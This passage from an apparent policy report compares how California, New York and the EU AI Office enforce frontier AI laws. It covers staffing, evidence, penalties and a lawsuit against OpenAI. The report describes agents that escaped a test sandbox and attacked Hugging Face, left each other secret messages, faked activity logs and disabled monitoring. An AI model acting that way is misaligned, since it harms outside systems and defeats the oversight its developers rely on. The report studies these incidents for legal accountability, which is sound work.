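The state then needs expert witnesses to explain the evidence to the court. California relied on a forensic accountant to count brochures and sales visits in its case against Johnson & Johnson. To sue a frontier developer, it would need someone who can read an AI agent's logs and say whether reasonable monitoring would have caught the agent in time. The developer's lawyers can question that expert, and would certainly ask who else has paid for the expert's work. Some of the best-qualified people have worked for a frontier developer or tested its models under contract.

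States can also hire private law firms. In 2010, in litigation over lead paint, the California Supreme Court allowed local governments to pay private lawyers a share of the money recovered in a public nuisance case, provided that government lawyers kept control of the case. This arrangement lets a small office sue a large company without paying the private lawyers in advance. It would be less attractive in a case brought under SB 53 alone, where the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

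Attorneys general often investigate together, sharing documents and costs while each state relies on its own law. They can assemble a large group quickly. In November 2026, 42 of them opposed a plan by the chatbot company Character.AI to auction its platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Joining an objection takes far less work than investigating a developer, though. Most of the 42 also have no frontier AI law to enforce, so in a joint case they would have to rely on consumer protection law, as states have generally done in AI cases so far (The Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026).

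### Testing the model

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent of the Commission's power to evaluate a model. Illinois relies on a private auditor instead.

An attorney general can still buy access to a released model, as any customer can, and see how it responds. That may be enough to show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to teenagers. But it can't show how a model that the developer uses only internally behaves, or how a released model behaves with its safeguards switched off.

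Discovery may also let a state test those models. California's rules of civil procedure let each side inspect, copy, test or sample electronic material that the other side holds, and New York's rules also provide for testing. A state could ask to run its own tests under these rules. The developer would object that this would expose its trade secrets and compromise its security, and a judge might order a compromise, such as tests on the developer's premises under a confidentiality order. Patent lawyers often inspect source code under similar conditions. But the state has to file a lawsuit first, so it cannot use discovery to find out whether it has a case.

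The lack of power to test models is less serious for enforcing SB 53 than it would be for enforcing the AI Act. To prove that a developer broke its own framework, the state usually has to show that the company skipped a promised test, which it can find in the company's records. The AI Office may have to show that a risk assessment was inadequate, and examining the model helps it do so.

### Incident reports and risk summaries

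An attorney general needs some reason to send a subpoena, and the most obvious one would be a report of a critical safety incident. In New York, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives these reports.

| Evidence | Who receives it | How it reaches the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, California | Office of Emergency Services | The agency may pass them on |
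| Incident reports, New York | DIGIT | DIGIT must consider passing them on |
| Incident reports, Illinois | State emergency agency and attorney general | Directly |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, California | Office of Emergency Services | Probably by subpoena |
| Summaries of risks from internal use, New York | DIGIT | DIGIT must consider passing them on |
| Employees' reports, California | Attorney general | Directly |
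| Unredacted frameworks, California | Nobody, but the developer must keep them | By subpoena |

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to set up an incident reporting system and review the reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. By September, legislators had given both jobs to the Office of Emergency Services.

The reports can be short. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* lists what DIGIT's reporting form must include: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's list is the same. A developer need not attach logs, so an attorney general could use a report to decide what to request, but the report would rarely prove much.

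When deciding whether to forward an incident report, DIGIT can consider the incident's severity, any continuing risk, trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. California's agency must weigh the last three strongly. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws, so journalists and rival companies cannot obtain them and alert the attorney general themselves.

California's rules on sharing reports cover incident reports and employee reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of these rules does not include the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. New York's sharing rules expressly include them. The summaries matter because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and the public learns little about that period. California's attorney general could still demand the summaries from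 the developer.

If a federal law ever sets incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as theirs, both states can accept the federal reports instead. In New York, the developer would have to send DIGIT a copy at the same time as it filed the federal report.

### Employees and published promises

Under SB 53, employees are the only source of inside information that goes directly to the attorney general. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This should leave a record of the warnings the company received and how it responded, which an attorney general would probably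 want to see.

The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed in September 2025, or employees outside the safety roles. Those employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected violations of law. But an engineer outside the safety roles who reports a grave danger that breaks no law may have no protection under either statute.

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, also covers independent contractors. In September 2026 the state's attorney general issued an alert urging people who work in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, according to The Legal 500.

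An attorney general can check developers against the commitments in their published frameworks and transparency reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but under SB 53 they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. A state lawyer who sees that a passage on monitoring has been redacted from a framework could therefore demand it. The lawyer can then use the transparency report, which must summarise the risk assessments for a new model, to check whether the developer did what the framework describes.

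### Outside audits

An auditor could supply some of the technical judgement that the states lack. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. If an auditor found that a developer had not substantially complied with its framework, the attorney general would have an excellent starting point for a case. A finding of compliance would help the developer just as much, so a careless audit could make the attorney general's job harder.

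Legislators cut SB 53's audit requirement, which would have given California's attorney general a summary within 30 days of each audit. A year later, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. The two main ones are SB 813 and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps a company or a state find an auditor, but it produces no evidence about a developer until somebody orders an audit.

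New York may go further with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which is not law. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would require yearly outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. The certification would give investigators a named person to question.

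### California's eight posts

The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 includes 6,093 positions for the department run by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). That total is a very poor measure of the staff available for AI enforcement, because it includes criminal investigators, forensic laboratories and the staff of the state's criminal history database. The Consumer Protection Section is one of twelve sections in a single legal division, and the agenda does not list its headcount.

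The governor proposed eight posts for SB 53, costing $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services would get two more posts, with $618,000, to receive the developers' reports. In March 2026, the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both requests open.

The eight posts come from the department's August 2025 estimate, which covered attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the Consumer Protection Section, with some money for outside consultants. It did not mention machine learning researchers. An IT specialist who can organise two million emails from a developer may not know how to judge its safety tests.

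When the department made that estimate, it expected to receive and review incident reports and publish a yearly digest of them. Those tasks have since gone to the Office of Emergency Services, but there are still eight posts. This should leave staff more time for investigations than the department assumed.

In the same budget, the department also asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, plus money for expert witnesses and for financial and software consultants. It expected them to litigate one or two cases at a time, with each taking about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle three to five cases at a time. A lawsuit against OpenAI would take far more work than one against a gambling app, so they could probably handle only one or two.

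Bonta can assign other staff as well. In February 2026 he said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, in The Star, 2026). *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that by late September he was calling OpenAI and Anthropic a top priority that needed "all hands on deck".

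A bill called SB 69 would have made such a programme a legal duty. It would have required the department to have a team responsible for AI and to recruit or train technical staff with knowledge of machine learning. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the department estimated the cost at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, more than three times the budget for SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB69* shows that an Assembly committee held the bill back in August 2025. No statute therefore requires Bonta's programme, and a later attorney general could close it.

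Money for large cases is also short. Penalties that the state wins under the Unfair Competition Law go into a fund that pays for more consumer protection cases. California lent $280 million from this fund to its general budget over two years. According to the Senate committee's agenda, the fund's projected balance for 2026–27 is $1.9 million, down from $216 million two years earlier, and the loan is expected to be repaid around 2027–28. The general budget, not the fund, pays for SB 53's eight posts. But the suit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law, and it could need expensive experts while the fund is nearly empty.

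Other work competes for the same lawyers. The California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) lists the department's new requests in May 2026, including $14.3 million for antitrust cases, $10.8 million for legal services to other state agencies, and permission to keep using up to $7.35 million to defend California against the federal government. It lists no new request for frontier AI. These requests came two months before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, so the next budget may well be different.

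### New York's two new offices

New York has one new office to collect reports and another to bring cases. Attorney General Letitia James announced the second, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November 2026. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hiring was under way, but EconoTimes gives no headcount.

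The Legal 500 describes ASSET as apparently the first state enforcement team to focus only on AI, although Bonta's programme may also qualify. The advertised jobs are for attorneys, so the unit will need another source for the technical expertise it is supposed to lend to other investigators. It will work closely with the office's existing Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

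Besides enforcing the law on frontier developers, ASSET will enforce laws on companion chatbots, synthetic performers in advertising, intimate images and data security, and it will draft policy proposals. With that many jobs, it could easily spend most of its first year on chatbots, because they produce more complaints and more identifiable victims than a missing risk summary does.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Its guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal-use risks, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The developers pay DIGIT's running costs, much as New York's banks and insurers pay for their supervision, so it competes less with other state services for money. Those payments don't obviously help the attorney general, who still has to fund ASSET's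 lawyers.

DIGIT's main advantage over California's agency is its power to make rules, which can cover information about what happened after a critical safety incident, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. If the first incident reports are only three sentences long, DIGIT could require the developer's own analysis of the cause. California has no similar way to update SB 53. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law each year, as McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* notes.

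New York's final law gives the Department of Financial Services power over reporting and publication, but does not let it decide how safe a frontier model must be. In January 2026, before the final amendment, Alston & Bird wrote that the department would set safety standards for frontier models.

### Are eight people enough?

The closest comparison for California's eight posts is the 35 to 72 people at the AI Office who probably supervise general-purpose models. This comparison omits the number of staff in New York and in Bonta's AI programme. But the AI Office almost certainly has several times as many people working on frontier developers as California planned for SB 53, and many of the AI Office's people have technical training.

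State attorneys general have more experience than the AI Office in taking large companies to court. California's Department of Justice spent over ten years on a case against Johnson & Johnson, from the investigation through the last appeal, and won $302 million. Its lawyers know how to question a hostile witness and defend a judgment on appeal. The AI Office has not yet defended a fine under its rules for models. Because several states can act, a developer cannot avoid scrutiny by winning over one attorney general, although only California can collect penalties under SB 53.

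Critics of state enforcement can reply that experience reviewing brochures does not help much in assessing AI models. A generalist lawyer may not notice that a safety report omits the most important test, or may accept a company's explanation because nobody in the office can say why it is wrong. Consultants can supply some of the missing expertise, but only after a lawyer has realised that there is something to ask them about.

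Many breaches of SB 53 are failures to publish, report or do something the company promised, and a competent lawyer with a subpoena can prove most of them. State attorneys general are worse placed when a breach depends on a technical question, such as whether a model that deceived its developer showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the developer's engineers decide that it didn't, the company files no incident report, and an attorney general may never learn of the deception unless an employee comes forward.

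Enforcing general consumer law requires more technical expertise. To win an injunction over unsafe testing, a state has to persuade a judge that the testing was dangerous, and the developer will call some of the world's leading specialists to testify that it was not. A team of eight lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and secretaries cannot rebut that testimony alone. California would need two or three outside experts willing to testify against a possible future employer, and enough money to keep them on the case for several years.

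## What have the two enforcers done since August 2026?

Both enforcers took up a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it of the attack.

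By early December, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. It had not issued any fines. Within about four months of the attack, California had investigated OpenAI, served a subpoena and sued, but no court had ruled on the case.

### The EU's first requests for information

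Mätzler dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know when the requests arrived, and because 24 August was a Monday and 29 August a Saturday. Both dates could be right if the AI Office sent the requests in batches.

The AI Office sent developers of some of the most advanced models questions about safety and security. It asked how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outside evaluators assess the models, and how they monitor the models once they are on the market. The Commission did not publish the developers' names at the time. Executive vice-president Virkkunen reportedly confirmed only that they included some of the leading developers.

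These questions may not quite cover what went wrong in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own research environment, and a developer could describe in detail how it monitors paying customers without revealing much about how it monitors its own experiments.

The AI Office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of the content used to train their models and had not joined its informal dialogues. It asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Mondaq, the Commission wants copyright holders to be able to check whether a developer used their work.

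This was a sensible way for a small office to start. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, and the office can send the same letter to 30 companies. Judging whether a developer's security measures are adequate takes far more time and expertise.

Model providers have to answer these letters, even though they are headed "Simple request for information". A company could ignore the informal dialogues without consequence, but it now risks a fine if it doesn't reply.

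Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their model counts as general-purpose and whether it carries systemic risk, drafted the documentation, and appointed a representative. On this reading, it expects them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

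Outsiders cannot tell how good the answers were. The Commission has to protect business secrets in them, so the public will probably learn what the companies wrote only if a case follows.

### The October inquiries

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Swiss news agency AWP noted that the Commission had previously confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies but had not named them.

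Both companies had already admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests, but the Commission still had to find out whether the companies had taken the precautions that the AI Act requires. According to AWP, the AI Office had been examining since August whether developers control their large models well enough to prevent them from launching cyberattacks on their own.

Virkkunen was sceptical of some of the industry's more alarming warnings, which she thought could be partly marketing. But she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear risk that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough.

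Her advice to keep a dangerous model off the market until testing is complete does not fully address the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing. A developer that follows it can still lose control of the model during the tests.

Given the procedure that the Commission must follow before it can fine either company, a fine by early December would have been surprising.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

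The dispute between the Commission and four members of the European Parliament is about Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission says it can act even during testing if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission's case may be easier than this dispute suggests, because one of the models had apparently already been released. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes OpenAI as naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also describes two models, one of which the public could not use. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would struggle to rely on an exclusion that ends when a model reaches the market.

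OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version. To measure how well its models could hack, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The Commission would answer that removing a filter does not create a new model. The Act gives no clear test for this, and the answer could matter a great deal because developers routinely experiment with unfiltered versions of models they already sell.

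The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the unreleased model's test became a real-world test once the agents were on the open internet and inside another company's servers. OpenAI would object that the Act means tests a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and that it never intended to run one. The Act's wording seems to favor OpenAI, though a court might hesitate to let a company benefit from failing to contain its own test.

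Some of the Act's duties begin before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk that is still in development. This helps the Commission show that the legislators meant to regulate at least part of development. But OpenAI can reply that the legislators wrote that duty expressly and could have done the same for accidents during testing.

The condition about the internal market is also harder to meet because Hugging Face is an American company, though European developers use it heavily. Another incident has a more direct link to Europe. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case in May 2026 in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

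Even if the Commission is right about testing, it may have trouble fining OpenAI for the German incident and the attack on Hugging Face, because both happened before it gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. To avoid the argument that no fine existed at the time, the Commission would want to show a breach that continued after that date, such as safeguards that remained inadequate or an incident report that OpenAI still had not filed.

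The Commission would therefore take a risk if its first fine were for the Hugging Face attack itself. It would have a stronger case against a company that had not published its training summary or had given incomplete answers to the August questions.

### How California came to sue

In early August, before California acted, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They told him to preserve documents and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, and warned that the company may have violated state and federal consumer law. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, they criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

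A preservation letter is a useful first step when much of the evidence is in computer logs. It costs the states almost nothing, and a company that deletes relevant records after receiving one will have trouble justifying the deletion to a judge.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further, subpoenaing OpenAI by 24 August, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The AI Office probably sent its first requests that day, and California's subpoena came more than a month later.

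Attorney General Rob Bonta announced California's formal investigation in September. His office served the subpoena on 30 September, judging by its announcement the next day. At a conference that month, Bonta said he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The lawsuit he filed on 16 November names only OpenAI.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes California's lawsuit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

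### What the state alleges

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets the state add other parties later. Everything that follows is an allegation by the state, which makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

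California makes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

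In its public nuisance claim, California argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet, and that the company has disrupted local organisations and services.

The state's main factual argument is that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. It says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, yet removed their safeguards in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The state thus presents the attack as an ordinary failure by a company that was rushing. If a judge accepts this argument, the state will not need to show that rogue AI is a new kind of threat.

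California also alleges that agents got into software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and that they gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. International Business Times UK reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

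OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Some coverage overstates what the figure means. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, for example, refers to "at least 80 reported cyber incidents", but losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean it attacked anyone, and nobody has independently confirmed all of the cases.

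The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. One lawsuit, still at its first stage, already involves as many people as California planned for enforcing all of SB 53, though the eight lawyers probably have other cases too.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told several news organisations that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed that their models also broke into outside systems, but a company cannot normally defend itself against an unfair competition claim by showing that its competitors did the same. The argument may help the state, because if every major lab had noticed the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

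In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri also pointed to the company's steps since July: detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy on disclosing such incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency. These steps matter for the nuisance claim because the state has to show a continuing danger.

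The state cites more recent disclosures as evidence that the danger continues. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Publishing such findings gives a company's opponents material for a lawsuit, which is a drawback of enforcing safety through the courts. If the case goes badly for OpenAI, other developers may publish less.

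Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack with OpenAI's permission, but their independent reports help the company's defence less than they first appear to. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, and the state's case depends on both.

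Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the California Attorney General's Office and would continue to do so, but the office accuses the company of stonewalling. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

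### Why SB 53 is missing from the case

The caption of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance. The state is not seeking the much larger penalty per violation under SB 53, its law for frontier AI developers. It is using the same kind of general law as Iowa and Alabama, which have no frontier AI law.

One reason is that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

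SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from the developer losing control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. As far as anyone knows, the attack on Hugging Face fell well short of all three.

An earlier draft of the law might have covered it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments in September 2025 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The same round of amendments also cut the maximum penalty.

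The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, does not require an injury. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is probably too simple, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A state lawyer could argue that no test was designed to provoke this behavior.

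The lawyer would then have to prove that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could quote Snow. A judge would be reluctant to penalise a company for not filing a report that the state's own agency had publicly called unnecessary.

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks or making false statements, even without a reportable incident. California's allegations about broken policies and misleading assurances sound similar. However, the internal policies in the complaint may not be the same as OpenAI's published framework, and the company could argue that it made its statements in good faith. SB 53 also would not give California the injunction it wants. If discovery produces evidence that OpenAI broke its framework, the state could ask to add an SB 53 claim.

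Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

He may well be right. Under SB 1047, developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about certain incidents, including a model autonomously doing something no user had asked for. The incident would not have needed to hurt anyone, but it would have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it qualified. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported stricter rules, argues the state could have begun setting up.

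Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53 to address frontier AI and that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing law.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the May incident in Germany either, or several similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The state learned of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI because its attorney general was investigating the company, not through SB 53.

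### What are 80 incidents worth?

If a court counted every one of 80 incidents as a violation by both named defendants, at the $2,500 that California is asking for, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

OpenAI took in that much from sales about every five minutes in the third quarter of 2026. To win even this small sum, the state would have to prove every incident and show that each was an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. An agent's brief escape that harmed nobody might not qualify.

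The total is very different if the court counts something else. In the table, the number of agents comes from International Business Times UK and the number of automated actions comes from KQED. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty against both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
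| An automated action in the attack | More than 17,000 | Over $85 million |
| A day of unsafe testing | 365 | $1.8 million |
| A Californian who read a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

A court is unlikely to count each agent or automated action as a separate violation. The Unfair Competition Law is about what a business does, and OpenAI did not make 17,000 separate decisions to attack Hugging Face. Counting each day as a violation makes more sense for a continuing practice but does not produce a large penalty.

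The state could therefore collect far more in penalties for the misleading statements than for the attack. If the court counted one violation for each person misled, as the California Supreme Court did for door-to-door sales in 1973, 80,000 readers could bring the penalties to OpenAI's maximum EU fine of about $400 million. But a court that counted each published statement once might find only a few dozen violations. OpenAI's safety pages are also less obviously sales material than the brochures in the Johnson & Johnson case, so the state may have trouble showing how many Californians the pages were likely to deceive.

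Counting matters less for the part of the case that could change how OpenAI works. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state wants the court to force the company to change its business practices. An order to test models safely has no cap on what it could cost OpenAI, and it could delay a new model for months. But a judge has to write an order precise enough for the company to follow. The judge will need advice on what makes a test environment secure, how closely a developer should monitor its agents, and when it should stop an experiment. So far, only developers have much experience with this.

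### What evidence each enforcer has

The Commission has the stronger tool for obtaining answers, though its results are less visible. If OpenAI had sent the Commission the kind of reply that California describes, the Commission could have fined it for the incomplete answer alone. No public information shows how OpenAI replied to the EU.

California has told the public much more than the AI Office has, partly because a plaintiff has to explain its case. Its most useful evidence is the admission of more than 80 incidents. The state lacks details of most of them, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that it has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. It can now use discovery to ask for logs and messages related to the incidents.

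| Date in 2026 | European Commission and AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers over model providers begin | SB 53 already in force since January |
| 10 August | | State official tells a hearing that the attack was not reportable under SB 53 |
| 24 August (29 August in one account) | First requests for information, to leading developers and more than 30 others | |
| September | | Attorney general announces a formal investigation |
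| 30 September | | Subpoena to OpenAI |
| By 14 October | Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic becomes public | |
| 16 November | | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Early December | No fine | No court ruling |
| Evidence obtained | Answers not public | Admission of more than 80 losses of control; public documents; a few dozen redacted messages |

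## How often do large maximum penalties become money paid?

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, and no court was known to have ordered a penalty under SB 53. The closest evidence comes from how the same kinds of enforcers have treated large technology companies under other laws. The Commission has fined three online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the two fines that outsiders can compare with the cap came to less than a tenth of it. State attorneys general have won or negotiated much larger sums, most of them from Meta. The largest, a $25 billion judgment in New Mexico, may be reduced or overturned on appeal.

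### The Commission's first fines on online platforms

Like the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, the Digital Services Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum under those AI Act rules.

The duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph notes in Lawfare. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. The fine concerned the blue checkmarks X sells to users, which the Commission considered deceptive, as well as the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X challenged the decision at the General Court in February 2026.

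If the Commission took as long under the AI Act, counting from August 2026, it would impose its first fine on a model provider in December 2028. The fine could well come sooner, because providers of newer models had already been subject to duties for a year when the enforcement powers began.

After fining X, the EU imposed larger fines on two Chinese online marketplaces, €200 million on Temu in May 2026 and €550 million on AliExpress in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). X, the only American company of the three, received the smallest fine. The difference may reflect only what each company did, though trade pressure from Washington could also have played a part.

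The AliExpress decision is especially useful for AI developers because much of it was about a poor risk assessment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, the company did not properly check whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. It also overestimated how well its systems caught them and relied on a single number to measure this. The Commission ran its own tests and found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. The AI Office could build a similar case against a model provider by showing that its model still gives dangerous answers the provider thought it had prevented. This could be harder to prove than the sale of unsafe toys, because a model may conceal what it can do.

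The Commission has also split one company's failings into separate decisions. It fined Temu for its risk assessment in May, then issued preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate too (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu may therefore receive a second fine. A model provider that assessed a risk badly and then failed to reduce it could also face two fines.

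Both marketplaces' fines were far below the cap, and payment is not certain. Alibaba, which owns AliExpress, had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, and Temu's parent PDD had about $54 billion in 2024. If the whole group's turnover counts, each fine was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percent of a year's revenue, or 7 to 8 percent of the maximum. These figures are approximate because the legal maximum depends on a later year's turnover. X is privately held and does not publish accounts, so its fine as a share of revenue is unknown. AliExpress still called its fine "disproportionate" and was considering its options, according to Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*.

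The Commission treated the newness of the Digital Services Act as a mitigating factor when it fined AliExpress, according to enikos.gr's *Γιατί η Κομισιόν επέβαλε πρόστιμο-μαμούθ 550 εκατ. ευρώ στην AliExpress*. The first AI developer it fines will surely ask for the same reduction. At 7.5 percent of the maximum, a developer with $20 billion in turnover would owe $45 million. That is less than the $50 million such a developer gained by skipping safety tests in the earlier example, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay.

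### Cases that end without a fine

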